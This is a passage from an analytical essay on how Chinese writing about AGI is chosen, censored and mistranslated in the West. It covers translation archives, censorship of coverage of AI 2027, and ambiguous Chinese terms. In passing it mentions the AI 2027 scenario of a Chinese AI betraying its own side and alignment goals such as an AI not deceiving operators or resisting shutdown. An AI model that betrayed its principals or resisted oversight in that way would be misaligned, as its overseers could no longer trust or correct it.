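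The procedure guards against cherry-picking within a topic, but the editors choose the topics, and they choose ones that matter to American policy. A fair sample of essays on the Soviet collapse, for example, will not include one on superintelligence.

The Center's list was nevertheless a little wider than its name suggests. Its first set of translations came from a 2019 round table on world politics, where speakers also made predictions about technology over the next century. Greer also promised essays on the history of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things) in China.

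The editors of Interpret: China consider an author's standing and influence, whether a text shows the range of debate, and whether its authors mean to signal a position at home or abroad. Zhao's essay on superintelligence could meet several of these criteria, but having an original idea about humanity is not one of them. The advisory board has 23 members, most of them specialists in foreign policy, defence or Chinese politics. Two are retired American intelligence officials, and no member is a philosopher or a novelist.

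Jude Blanchette, who co-directed the project, acknowledged at the Center for Strategic Translation's Washington panel that choosing texts is very subjective and that "there is not a science for this". He said that the choices affect American politics, and that people on all sides dig up a single document to support a story about China.

The project has also corrected some American misconceptions. Moriyasu reports that in March 2023 Blanchette gave a panel of defence experts 87 pages of translated Chinese papers on American strategy. Sean Monaghan, a visiting fellow at CSIS, had expected Sun Tzu, the ancient military thinker, but the papers reminded him of Thomas Schelling, the American game theorist. Elbridge Colby, a former Pentagon official, noted that one paper correctly described much of the American military build-up as defensive.

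Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund argued that officials who follow Chinese debates can notice misunderstandings early, which could help to prevent a war. One such misunderstanding arose in October 2020, when American intelligence suggested that Beijing expected an American attack in the South China Sea. America's top general phoned his Chinese counterpart to say that none was coming.

These benefits come from taking Chinese authors seriously. But all three papers were about strategy, so the panel learned mainly that Chinese strategists resemble American ones.

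### AI texts in two collections

A rough comparison of the ten summaries on CSIS's *Translation Tag* page for AI in September 2025 and the ten articles in ChinAI's July 2026 reader vote shows how the choices differ. The table sorts each text by its main subject, based on the summary alone.

| Main subject | Interpret: China | ChinAI |
|---|---|---|
| Security, war and foreign relations | 4 | 1 |
| Government plans, speeches and rules | 4 | 0 |
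| Companies, products and industry | 1 | 6 |
| Work, education and social life | 1 | 2 |
| Safety testing | 0 | 1 |

The CSIS texts include a Peking University scholar's lessons from Ukraine for intelligence gathering and a proposal by Tsinghua researchers for American–Chinese talks on AI. Six of the ten CSIS texts come from party or state bodies or report what officials said. In ChinAI's round, the only such text is the safety test from the ministry think tank CAICT. Ding's other choices include an article on why most companion robots lose their users within a month and a lecture on whether a degree from a famous university will still matter.

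The samples are tiny, and another reader might classify one or two texts differently. For instance, an article about code that Anthropic used to identify Chinese users is about both a product and the rivalry between the United States and China. ChinAI's ten texts were candidates for translation, and they are newer than the CSIS texts.

The pattern fits the critics' description of CSIS, but neither list contains an essay on superintelligence. Ruixiang Li's piece on quasi-sovereign AI companies comes closest. A security motive cannot explain Ding's choices, since covering security is not his job. He translated Zhao in 2018, but in this round business news took up most of the space that philosophy might have had. The Chinese technology press, where Ding finds many of his articles, publishes far more about companies than about the fate of humanity.

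When editors choose a text for policy reasons, their framing can also hide a larger idea in it. When CSIS published four AI documents in April 2024, it asked two analysts to consider, among other things, the implications for competition with the United States. One document reported a speech in which Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, said he expected AGI to merge with biological and physical systems, and human brains to work with computers.

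In *Chinese Assessments of AI*, the analysts Arcesati and Creemers mainly discuss what Wu's speech means for industry and productivity, which is a sensible way to read a minister. But Wu was also describing what human beings might become, and a reader who knew Yang Qingfeng's prediction that some people will join their minds to machines could compare the two.

CSET's editors frame AI texts in a similar way. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* of AI white papers recommends them as evidence of how Chinese experts rate their industry's competitiveness. A later snapshot, from December 2025, treats safety standards as evidence of what Party leaders fear chatbots might say. Sinification's editors, who do choose essays with broad arguments, published Di's under the English title *China's AI Strategy*. From that title, readers would expect Di's plan to win over the rest of the world far more than his prediction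 of a society in which most people are poor and idle.

### What the Chinese state pays to translate

Chinese officials also choose texts for translation. Since 2010 the state has run the Chinese Academic Translation Project, which pays to publish Chinese scholarship abroad. In its call for topics, *关于征集2024-2025年度国家社科基金中华学术外译项目选题的通知* (2024), the National Office for Philosophy and Social Sciences asks for outstanding works that respected foreign publishers can bring into mainstream distribution. Translations may be into English, French, Russian, Arabic, Spanish or other languages, and cover 26 disciplines. The stated aim is to increase the international influence of Chinese scholarship.

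The call requires topics to keep to the "correct orientation" (正确导向). The copy that Shanghai University of Finance and Economics posted for its staff, *关于征集2024-2025年度国家社科基金中华学术外译项目选题的通知*, lists the priorities. Studies of Xi Jinping Thought and of Marxism adapted to China come first, followed by China's recent achievements, traditional culture, and new theories that build an independent Chinese system of knowledge. The last group covers Xi's global initiatives and matters that concern all countries.

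A book on superintelligence could qualify as new theory or as a work on a common concern, especially if it drew on Confucian or Daoist ideas. But Di's prediction that rulers will pay off whoever alarms them most would be much harder to reconcile with the correct orientation.

The project approved 257 proposals in 2025, 17 of them as key projects, according to South China University of Technology's *School Approved for Key and General Projects*. That is one more than the number of books Pavón-Belizón found in English translation over 31 years, although the 257 include translations into other languages and some may never be published. Nankai University's *The List Of Chinese Academic Translation Projects* (2019) lists an earlier selection, a general theory of socialist political economy. Jinan University (2021) announced the selection of *The Myths That Made a Nation*, which uses myths shared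 by several ethnic groups to tell a story of national cohesion.

Chinese researchers have criticised the results. *中华学术外译语言学项目统计分析及译传策略*, a study of the project's linguistics titles from 2010 to 2022, found that most were about the Chinese language and that they circulated little abroad. It recommended a wider range of topics and closer cooperation between authors, publishers and translators. Foreign linguists who do not work on Chinese would have little reason to read the books, even in good English.

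In *A policy trajectory analysis of the internationalisation of Chinese humanities*, Xu (2021) finds a tension in state policy. Since 1978 the state has wanted Chinese scholars to take part in international research and also to develop distinctively Chinese theories, and it has mixed openness with ideological vigilance. Chinese science has become prominent around the world, while the humanities and social sciences are much less visible. Scientists can send a result straight to an international journal, but a philosopher who needs state money for a translation has to satisfy a committee in Beijing and then a foreign publisher, and the two may want different books.

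State translators also adapt political texts for foreigners. Pan, Kim and Li (2020), in *Institutional versus individual translations of Chinese political texts*, compared official translations with those of an individual translator. The official versions regularly changed how the text addresses readers, describes actions and identifies the people involved, while the individual's were rather literal. They link these changes to the state's aim of presenting China to the world. An August 2026 article in a Chinese social-science newspaper, which Sinocism shared as *Strengthening Translation Capacity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise describes better translation as valuable, partly because it would improve China's international communication.

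American security funders and the Chinese state thus both pay mainly for texts that tell foreigners about China. The Americans fund texts about its intentions, and the state funds texts about its merits. Essays on whether humanity should build a superintelligence are not mainly about China, so both can easily overlook them.

### Editors with other aims

David Ownby's work starts from a different complaint, that few outsiders are familiar with Chinese ideas. *What is China thinking?* (2020), The China Project's profile of his website, contrasts this with the time when the United States overtook Britain and people in the two countries read each other's novels and poems.

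Ownby and two other historians set out to find texts that had interested Chinese readers, caused controversy among them or proved influential over time, according to The China Story's *Reading and Writing the Chinese Dream*. Ownby told CACR that he looks in mainstream publications for authors who write for more than an academic audience. These criteria give more weight to a text's importance in China than to Washington's concerns.

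At the Washington panel he gave the example of Yao Yang, an economist who headed a school at Peking University and thought Confucian ideas about merit and hierarchy could help Western democracies out of their crisis. On 2 July 2021, the day after the Party's centenary, Yao published a long article in *Beijing Cultural Review* arguing that China should adapt Marxism through Confucianism. The Party had been promoting a Chinese Marxism for months without mentioning Confucius, and Yao did not mention Xi. Ownby sees the article as a kind of resistance. An editor choosing texts for security purposes might also have wanted it, because it shows a prominent economist departing from the Party's line.

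But Ownby's choices include little writing on advanced AI either. The list of themes on his site, Reading the China Dream, includes tianxia, Confucianism, liberalism, gender and Donald Trump, but not AI. One post there, *Trump Supporters and ChatGPT* (2023), introduced a text on the chatbot.

ChinAI's readers can influence what Ding translates, and they can read everything for free because subscriptions work like donations. Ding also publishes essays he disagrees with. When he ran one from *Beijing Cultural Review* on socialist open-source AI, he called some of its comparisons "overly crude" but thought English readers should know how an influential platform for liberal Chinese intellectuals saw the subject.

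The Berggruen Institute's magazine, *Noema*, comes closest to what the critics want. It published Bing Song's article on Chinese traditions and AI, which she wrote for English readers. This approach needs no translation, but it limits the magazine to Chinese thinkers who can write in English or find an editor to help. Song's choices as an editor have a slant too, since someone who wants to show the value of Chinese traditions will prefer authors who use them. Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun, who argue from functionalism and game theory, would be less useful to her.

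### Whether security money crowds out other work

Defenders of the archives can reply that many of these translations would not exist without policy interest. Interpret: China had published 200 translations by March 2023, little more than a year after it began. Without that interest, its foundation grants would probably not have gone to an archive of philosophy instead.

Security funding also trains people who do other work. Marianne Lu, who translated and introduced the *Beijing Cultural Review* essay for ChinAI, was a technology and security policy fellow at RAND, an American research organisation that works largely on defence. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) produced the English version of Zhu Song-Chun's interview. As governments start treating AGI as a strategic matter, editors concerned with security will have more reason to translate what Chinese scientists think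 about it.

They would still read those scientists mainly for clues about what China will do. A scientist's claim that language models cannot lead to AGI would interest them more as a sign that China may not be racing to build it than as an argument that might be right. Think tanks probably spend money on translation that would not otherwise go to it, but translators are scarce, and one hired to work on standards and five-year plans has less time for essays.

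The security motive therefore explains what is in the policy archives much better than it explains the shortage of philosophy elsewhere. Ownby and Ding choose texts for other reasons, but they have translated little on superintelligence since Zhao's essay. Song's volume shows that a foundation with no security brief will sometimes pay for such work. Few others have, although one funder could commission ten essays a year for a small fraction of the cost of running a think tank.

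## The view that censorship and borrowed ideas leave little to read

Sceptics doubt that Chinese authors write ten essays a year worth paying to translate. They argue that censorship limits what authors in China can publish, so a foreigner can't easily distinguish what an author believes from what the author is required to say. They add that much Chinese discussion of AGI repeats English-language sources, which English speakers can read in the original.

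### What authors in China can say

Law's *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026) explains that censorship in China covers both the public and the private domain and now relies on powerful AI systems. Besides banning topics, China has since 2022 required automated recommendations to "actively spread positive energy" and conform to "mainstream values", according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI powered censorship system* (2025). Rules from 2023 require chatbots and other generative AI services to uphold the state's "Socialist Core Values" and forbid their makers to train them on censored material.

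None of this forbids an essay on superintelligence. But an editor may well wonder whether an essay on the end of humanity counts as "positive energy", and a platform can limit its reach without deleting it. Platforms also delete posts. In May 2024 a WeChat author described how much of the older Chinese internet had vanished, and by the next day the post had been replaced by a notice saying it violated regulations.

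Officials also have a reason to discourage gloom about AI, because they are promoting it as a source of economic growth. The New York Times' *Where Are China’s A.I. Doomers?* (2026) reports that censors removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars, and that state media compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddite movement. The newspaper's *China Punishes ‘Excessively Pessimistic’ Social Media Users* (2025) describes a wider campaign against pessimism online. These controls make it harder to interpret a KPMG survey in which 69 per cent of people in China, but only 35 per cent of Americans, said that AI's benefits outweigh its risks. Asterisk's *China’s Last Bus* says that the enthusiasm seems real, but that many Chinese people remember millions losing their jobs in the 1990s, and an outsider may be unable to tell their hope from their fear.

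Writers on the political dangers of AI have an official account to draw on. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay in September 2026 on six risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime. Chen accused "hostile forces" of using deepfakes and automated trolls to wage cognitive war on China. Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster that summarised the Financial Times' report, noted that the ministry said nothing about human extinction and did not ask Chinese companies to slow down.

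A scholar who writes about AI and politics can safely repeat what officials say about foreign enemies. Yang Xiaotong (杨晓彤, 2025), a researcher at Zhejiang University, ends the abstract of a paper on generative AI and ideology by opposing "unilateral digital hegemony" and supporting a "digital community of common destiny", both close to phrases that officials use. A foreigner who has only the paper cannot tell whether Yang believes these phrases or added them to please a journal.

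Censorship can mislead even people who never read a Chinese essay. Waight (2026) shows that material scripted by the Chinese state appears in the training data of language models, and that models describe governments more favourably when answering in the languages of countries with less media freedom. A chatbot asked in Chinese what people in China think of AI may therefore give a skewed answer.

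### Chinese coverage of *AI 2027*

The most detailed evidence of what Chinese authors cut comes from their coverage of *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, an American company and a Chinese one, DeepCent, race towards superintelligence. Chinese spies steal an American model, and a Chinese AI later betrays its own side.

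For *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, two pseudonymous researchers, jeanne_ and eeeee, searched Chinese news sites, video platforms, forums, microblogs and personal blogs, and used an AI research tool to find more. They concentrated on 4 to 7 April, the first days after the AI 2027 report was published, and analysed nine items.

| Item | Where it appeared | Treatment of the US–China rivalry |
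|---|---|---|
| Article by AI Era | WeChat, Sina Finance, The Paper | Left out of the timeline |
| Subtitled excerpt of a podcast with two of the scenario's authors | Bilibili | Stops before the part on the race with China |
| Post by Liu Pangpang | Tencent News | Left out, apart from a joke about China "awakening" |
| Short summary | Yumiok, a small website | Left out |
| Post by an account linked to Peking University | Weibo | Brief mention |
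| Video walkthrough by 7okis | Bilibili | Mostly kept, without the "race" ending or the protests against the Chinese state |
| Discussion thread | Zhihu | Open discussion, with many complaints of bias against China |
| Post by Liu Wei | Personal blog | Discussed, with "East Big" (东大) standing for China |
| "A science fiction article" | Juejin, a site for programmers | Discussed, including Taiwan and the stolen model |

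By this count four items dropped the rivalry, two kept part of it and three discussed it. The most heavily cut article was also the most widely distributed, through The Paper and Sina Finance, which both have large audiences. The faithful retelling on Juejin had 24 views after two weeks. Its author presented the scenario as science fiction, which probably made it safer to mention Taiwan.

The Zhihu thread is the exception, with about 155,000 views and more than 36 answers. Some users dismissed the scenario as semi-science fiction or an attempt to influence American policy. Others asked whether alignment is as hard as Kokotajlo and his co-authors assume, and whether companies should develop AGI behind closed doors. They seem to have read the English original, because the only full Chinese translation the researchers found, which its publisher attributed to Google's Gemini 2.5, had 105 views.

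The researchers think most authors cut their own texts to protect their accounts. For the AI Era article, they also consider an editor's advice, a publisher's guidelines and an order from above, and they do not choose between these explanations. Readers in China could still open the *AI 2027* website without special software, which is some evidence against a general ban. The researchers suggest that censors care most about texts that could mobilise large numbers of people, and few people were reading these articles.

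The sample is small, at nine items from four days, and may be skewed because a search would miss anything censors had already deleted. Several items describe the scenario as 76 pages long, although it has 71. This shared error is a small sign of copying, which supports the sceptics' second argument.

The larger study by AI Frontiers supports the same conclusion. Only 43 per cent of its 61 mainland sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four Western essays. The figure was 60 per cent for *AI 2027* but only 18 per cent for *The Adolescence of Technology* by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, which treats the Chinese Communist Party as a grave danger. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial site, translated almost all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Party. A headhunting firm changed "CCP" to "large state entities". AI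 Frontiers attributes most of the cuts to individual editors, some of whom may have thought their readers cared more about technology than geopolitics.

Both studies compare a foreign text with its Chinese version. An original Chinese essay has no uncut version, so nobody can measure its omissions in the same way. Still, the two studies give a rough idea of where to expect gaps. The translations kept warnings about alignment and loss of control largely intact, but cut material on the Party and its rivalry with America. Foreign readers can therefore expect Chinese writing to be fairly frank about machine minds and human purpose, and much less so about who in China would control a superintelligence. That gap is serious because any account of civilisation after superintelligence must address who controls it.

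### The "Way to AGI" wiki

The second argument, that Chinese discussion is mostly borrowed, gets some support from "Way to AGI", a wiki that Chinese AI enthusiasts started in April 2023 on Feishu, an office platform owned by ByteDance. The wiki has had more than two million visitors. Qian reviews its contents in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*.

The wiki ranks 26 "AI leaders", and the top four are Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman. The highest-ranked person based in China is Robin Li of Baidu, in ninth place. The wiki quotes each leader, but only two of the quotations are about AGI. Six of the seven introductory texts are translations from English. The wiki also recommends 129 foreign sources of information, and Qian counts three that focus on AGI, among them Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction. Many of the rest cover investment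 or large technology companies.

Among hundreds of documents, Qian found two articles about AGI itself, both by the same author. One reviews 2023 and the other forecasts 2024, and both are mainly about business. Near the end of the forecast, the author starts to discuss who might monopolise AGI but stops because "there is no point simply talking about this problem". Volunteers began a database of research papers on AI agents in mid-2023 and abandoned it by December, and they stopped updating a handbook of the world's AI laws in 2024. Tutorials on building and selling chatbots did better, and some of the writers use them to advertise paid courses that cost up to 5,000 yuan (about $700).

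The wiki is good evidence about hobbyists who hope to earn money from AI, many of them anxious about their jobs, but poor evidence about Chinese thought in general. A list of foreign sources will naturally name many foreigners, and an English-language site for people who want to sell chatbots would probably contain just as little about superintelligence. Qian herself advises anyone asking how seriously China takes AGI to decide first what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China.

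### An engineer on China's "faith gap"

An insider's account is harder to dismiss. Afra Wang's *Topology of "China AI"* (2025) includes one from an engineer she calls H, who leads an open-source project at one of China's largest technology companies and cannot give his name or his employer's. He starts the day with X and LessWrong, an English-language forum where people have debated AI risk for years.

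H says that "Chinese AI" is "merely a geopolitical label". Language models everywhere compress and regenerate the data that people collect for them, and the main Chinese models differ so much technically that the label tells you little about any of them. If he is right, it would be a mistake to look for one Chinese view of AI in what the models' makers write.

He is also scathing about the discussion in China. After ChatGPT appeared, he deleted Zhihu because he found only "recycled content and secondhand takes" there. He thinks China's AI scene is inventive but suffers from "metaphysical poverty", with everyone too busy building the technology to ask what it fundamentally is, whereas Silicon Valley has too many philosopher kings. He partly blames deference, saying that nobody publicly criticises senior Chinese academicians because they hold ranks equivalent to ministers, while anybody can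 contradict an expert on X.

Afra Wang suggests that few people in China believe in AGI, by which she means superintelligence, and that founders use the word to gain prestige and subsidies. She calls this shortage of believers a "faith gap". H agrees completely and can name perhaps one true believer in the industry, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek. Liang is convinced that AGI must be "sparse", meaning that, like the brain, it should use only a small part of itself at a time.

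Liang might be the most interesting Chinese author on AGI if he wrote about it freely. But H says DeepSeek needs approval from the Party's propaganda department in Hangzhou for its external communications. H attributes this mainly to cities protecting their prize companies and says the central government has little to do with it, but foreign readers lose out either way.

His account has limits. He left Zhihu years before its users argued about *AI 2027*, and his "perhaps one" believer is hard to reconcile with Huang Tiejun, who thinks researchers have already found the path to AGI, or with Yang Zhilin, who defends pursuing it. He also describes engineers, while the philosophers at Fudan University discuss plenty of metaphysics. His own habits suggest another reason why the Chinese discussion looks thin. Some of its best-informed participants argue on English-language forums, where readers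 may not know that they are Chinese.

### Critical and original essays

Critical writing does appear in mainland China, where Zhao Tingyang warned that superintelligence could end human existence and the literary scholar Tao Dongfeng, in *Beware the Authoritarian Biopolitics of the AI Age*, warned that AI could lead to a new fascism. Cowhig (2026), in *2025*, summarises a conference at which young Chinese scholars discussed political pressure on AI models, including DeepSeek. The conference is weaker evidence about the mainland because some of these scholars live abroad and can speak more freely.

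A borrowed starting point can still lead to an original conclusion. Early in 2026 the investor Bob Chen parodied an American report that imagined AI wrecking the world economy in 2028, and an American could hardly have written his version. In *The 2028 Chinese Intelligence Crisis*, China escapes because so little of its economy is digital enough for AI to replace. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* quotes Chen's description of state employees who hold meetings in antique conference rooms, where staff top up the tea every ten minutes and nobody takes notes that an AI could read.

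Wang Huanchao, a senior researcher at Tencent Research Institute, borrows more heavily. In *Value alignment is a pseudo-concept*, which Qian published in an AI translation, he cites Bostrom, John Rawls and Walter Benjamin, and his examples are almost all American. He takes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin the idea that values such as liberty and equality conflict and can't be measured on a common scale, so engineers cannot copy "human values" into a machine. He adds that nobody has been elected to speak for humanity. Wang concludes that a few companies on the American West Coast are writing values on everyone's behalf, which he calls "value ghostwriting", and that what they call alignment is mostly "theatre" that calms the public. He wants open deliberation among everyone affected, and audits of what companies spend on alignment.

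His argument from Berlin is weak, because people who disagree about liberty and equality can still agree that an AI should not deceive its operators or resist being switched off, which is what much alignment research is about. Qian thinks he is too harsh on the researchers. The ghostwriting charge is stronger, but it also applies to China, where rules require every chatbot to uphold Socialist Core Values and so settle the question of values for everyone. The only ghostwriters he names are American companies. His essay is therefore good evidence against the claim that Chinese authors only repeat Western ones, but it also shows how hard it is to tell why an author leaves something out.

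Chinese authors can borrow from critics of Silicon Valley as easily as from its admirers. In May 2026 a journal at Jishou University published a translated paper by Federico Cugurullo, a geographer at Trinity College Dublin. He argues that a few powerful groups control AI, so people have not lost control of it. Wang's complaint is similar, and parts of it will be familiar to English speakers who know Cugurullo's argument.

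### Money and Western writing

Defenders of Chinese writing point out that Western authors face pressure too. Amodei sells AI, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay *Situational Awareness* on the coming of superintelligence, runs a hedge fund. AI Frontiers found that the fund's returns brought his essay a second wave of Chinese coverage. In an editorial that Ding translated, *Beijing Cultural Review* accuses right-wing investors such as Peter Thiel of playing up the rivalry with China for their own benefit. Qian notes that suspicion of AI companies' motives is common in China but not unique to it.

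A reader who discounts Chinese essays because of political pressure should also discount some Western ones because of money, but money mostly affects which essays become famous. An American who thinks Amodei is serving his shareholders can publish a reply the same day, and readers can compare the two. If a Chinese editor drops a paragraph about the Party, no rival journal on the mainland is likely to print it. The charge of self-interest is also convenient for Chinese officials. When Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, Global Times, a nationalist newspaper tied to the Party, attributed his call to "commercial interests".

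The sceptics' view is also weak as an explanation of why the West reads so little of this writing, because few English speakers have read enough of it to reject it. Ding, who has, did find the Chinese debate on long-term safety less deep in 2023, and his judgement counts for more than a general suspicion of censored texts.

### Reading between the lines

To judge what a Chinese author thinks, a reader first needs to know the official line, which can change within months. On AI and jobs, for example, *People's Daily* has promoted retraining and presented data labelling as an exciting new career. In June 2026 the trade unions' newspaper, *Workers' Daily*, urged the government to protect employees, in an editorial that Bloomberg's *AI Sparks Alarm in China With Call to Protect Worker Rights* (2026) called "unusually blunt". On 23 October the State Council asked local governments to be careful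 about the pace of AI in labour-intensive industries. An economist who urged caution a year earlier was therefore taking more of a risk than one who did so in November, when it was the government's own position.

That background makes it easier to see where an author hedges. In Sinification's *China’s AI Jobs Problem*, Huang Yiping of Peking University warns that falling wages could weaken demand and push firms to replace still more workers, but he blames nobody. Zhou Tianyong, once a researcher at the Central Party School, is blunter and asks who will buy all the goods that machines make. The official case for spreading AI quickly includes no good answer to that question.

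A short passage in Luo Biliang's (罗必良, 2025) *利维坦：从农业到人工智能* ("Leviathan: From Agriculture to Artificial Intelligence") mixes all of these. Luo, an agricultural economist in Guangzhou, opens with the 2023 Asian Games in Hangzhou, where the organisers combined the health codes, purchases and movements of three million spectators into digital profiles. This let them spot dangerous crowds and steer people elsewhere with coupons. Luo writes that this is by no means an isolated case, and that human society has always looked for more efficient systems of control, from farming settlements to assembly lines to algorithms.

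The description of the Games mentions safety and coupons, contains no complaint, and could come from a press release. The last sentence hedges by moving from Hangzhou to the whole of humanity, so that no particular government is at fault. Luo expresses his independent view through how he arranges the material. He names the essay after Hobbes's metaphor for the state and begins its history of control with a recent Chinese event that officials were proud of.

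In the abstract, Luo calls for "ecological co-prosperity" (生态共荣) to replace the worship of efficiency. The phrase sounds like an official slogan, and the argument would lose nothing without it. He also wants transparent algorithms instead of "data black boxes". Applied to Hangzhou, that is a real demand, since the organisers would have to tell spectators what data they collected. He blames the controlling Leviathan on each era's "mechanism of social choice" rather than on engineers, but does not say who chooses.

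This reading could be wrong. Luo may just have wanted a familiar example, and a reader looking for dissent can find it where none was intended. Tao's translators and commentators face the same problem with his foreign examples, which may be an indirect way of discussing China or may simply be his subject. Tanner Greer said at the Center for Strategic Translation's Washington panel that Chinese authors often write about America as a proxy for their own society, because they can discuss America more freely. At the same panel, David Ownby advised reading five texts on the same subject before trusting your understanding of one. For Luo, that would mean checking how other scholars describe the Games and whether he has written about surveillance elsewhere.

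## The view that key terms change meaning in English

Even a reader who recognises the slogans and hedges in a Chinese essay can misread it in translation, because some of its most important words don't mean quite the same thing in English. English readers take words such as "civilisation" or "AGI" in the sense they already know, and so misunderstand what the author wants or fears. People who stress this problem think that translating more texts, or choosing them better, will not be enough to solve it.

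### Four short cases

The Chinese term for artificial intelligence, 人工智能 (rengong zhineng), reached China from Japan in the mid-twentieth century. Konior, Greenspan and Garton argue in *China and AI* that its associations differ from those of the English term. "Artificial" suggests artifice, and so something alien to humanity, while the first two Chinese characters mean "person" and "work". They would translate the term as "humanmade intelligence" and think the Chinese concept centres on the human. They also mention a Chinese joke that many products sold as AI contain more rengong (manual labour) than zhineng (intelligence), because large numbers of workers code the data by hand.

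The joke shows that Chinese speakers can hear the labour in the word when they want to, but they probably don't usually notice it. 人工 also appears in the everyday words for an artificial lake and artificial respiration, and English "artificial" goes back to a Latin word for craft. Chinese philosophers also disagree about AI while using the same four-character term for it. Gai Fei looks forward to superintelligence, while Gan Chunsong dreads it.

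安全 (anquan) causes more practical trouble, because an English translator has to choose between "safety", which usually means preventing accidents and unintended harm, and "security", which means protection from enemies, thieves and spies. In the Chinese text of the 2026 Five-Year Plan, 安全 applies to nuclear power stations, low-altitude flights, data, grain supplies and the nation.

One of the plan's research priorities is 人工智能数据治理和安全技术. Euclera's version, which is on the Austrian Federal Economic Chamber's website, translates this as AI data governance and "security". Claude's translation, shared by Sinocism, has "safety technology" instead. An American reader will take the first to be about hackers and leaks, but may take the second to mean that the state is funding alignment research. The Chinese word 安全 can mean either. Its place next to data governance slightly favours "security", but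 finding out how much China spends on alignment requires looking at the projects themselves.

文明 (wenming) is usually translated as "civilisation", but the plan uses it in several senses. It calls for "material civilisation" and "spiritual civilisation" to support each other, an old Party pairing that roughly means prosperity and good morals. It also calls for a higher level of "social 文明", a goal it explains in terms of cultural confidence, mainstream opinion and Socialist Core Values. "Civility" would be closer there. A later chapter, on spreading the influence of Chinese civilisation abroad, uses the word in the sense English readers expect.

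Philosophers often use 文明 in a much broader sense than officials do. Zhao Tingyang counts a change as a turning point in history if it alters the structure of a civilisation, and Yang Qingfeng fears a "civilizational reset". So when a Chinese scholar writes that AI should raise the level of 文明, the scholar may mean the future of the species or may only be repeating an official goal about public morals. Chinese readers can often tell which from the surrounding phrases, but many of those phrases no longer sound official in English.

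Translators usually leave tianxia (天下) untranslated, which avoids a wrong word but makes readers guess the meaning. In the ancient *Book of Songs*, all land under heaven belongs to the king, and for centuries officials used tianxia for the emperor's realm. Zhao uses it for a political order that includes the whole world, which he considers a condition for living safely with superintelligence. Readers who know only the imperial sense could mistake this for a call for Chinese rule, while those who know only Zhao's definition won't see why the word makes some foreigners suspicious. A sentence or two of explanation would help both.

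### How 通用人工智能 got its name

The longest argument is over 通用人工智能 (tongyong rengong zhineng), which some translators render as "AGI" and others as "general-purpose AI". In Kuo's interview for The Diplomat, CSET researchers William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang explain that Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who spent years in China, popularised "AGI" in the early 2000s, and that his colleague Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same idea. The Chinese term literally means "general artificial intelligence". Goertzel later said he preferred this word order but kept "AGI" because he thought people might misunderstand "GAI".

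The word order makes some difference. "Artificial general intelligence" is an artificial version of general intelligence, which people already have. "General artificial intelligence", the order used in Chinese, is AI that happens to be general, and its natural opposite is specialised AI (专用人工智能). 通用 on its own is an ordinary word for things with many uses, such as a part that fits several machines, so someone who has never heard of Goertzel or Wang could easily take the whole term to mean AI with many uses.

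Chinese authors have used it in at least three senses:

- Today's large models, which can write, translate and answer questions without a separate program for each task.
- A future AI that is much more versatile than today's models, with no claim about how it compares with people.
- Human-level AI, which is what English speakers usually mean by AGI.

Examples of the first sense are common in the industry press. In June 2024 China Electronics News (2024) wrote that AI had already entered a stage of 通用人工智能 "represented by large models" (以大模型为代表). Translating the term as "AGI" here would turn the sentence into a claim that human-level AI had arrived. CCID (2025), a report by a Chinese research institute for the electronics industry, describes the state of the 通用人工智能 industry using the world market for large language models, which was forecast to grow by almost 80 per cent a year. Human-level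 AI had no sales in 2025, so the institute must have meant the models that companies were already selling.

Company founders are more likely to mean human-level AI, and they often write "AGI" in Latin letters in the middle of a Chinese sentence. *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026), an issue of Kyle Chan's newsletter on Chinese industry, gives several examples. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, uses the term in a way that English readers can understand without explanation. He defines AGI as a system with human-level general cognitive abilities, and expects a superintelligence that improves itself to follow.

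### The term in four policy documents

Government documents are harder to interpret because they rarely define the term and give little context for it. The table gives the wording with both English readings.

| Document | Chinese | As "general-purpose AI" | As "AGI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Council AI plan, July 2017 | 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论 | data-driven mathematical models and theories for general-purpose AI | data-driven mathematical models and theories of AGI |
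| *People's Daily* headline on the Politburo's statement of April 2023 | 重视通用人工智能发展 | take the development of general-purpose AI seriously | take the development of AGI seriously |
| State Council "AI+" plan, August 2025 | no direct mention | none | none |
| Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | 探索通用人工智能发展路径 | explore ways to develop general-purpose AI | explore paths to AGI |

The State Council's 2017 plan mentions the term once, in passing, as a subject for research. Zilan Qian thinks a reader could safely take it to mean general-purpose AI. Most AI at the time was specialised. DeepMind's AlphaGo, for example, had beaten the world's best Go players but could do nothing else. It therefore made sense to research the mathematics of more versatile systems, whether or not anyone expected them to match people. The scientists who advised the drafters may have had Goertzel's idea in mind, but nothing in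 the phrase shows it, so "general-purpose AI" is the better reading.

In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so top leaders, called for the development of 通用人工智能 and an "innovation ecosystem" around it. In an anonymous 2025 piece for ChinaTalk, a Believer, who thinks China is racing to build AGI, and a Sceptic argue about what this meant. The Sceptic points out that the top leaders had never used the term before, and says they were probably thinking of large language models because ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier. The Believer replies that everyone was talking about AGI that spring, and that the leaders would surely have discussed human-level AI if they used such a word at such an important meeting.

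The Sceptic turns to *People's Daily*, since party media usually explain a new policy phrase soon after the leadership has used it. A couple of months later, the paper ran an article that distinguished 通用人工智能 from specialised AI and described it as still in its "early stages". The Sceptic and Chan both conclude that the leaders meant AI that can do many tasks and were not thinking of AI that outsmarts people.

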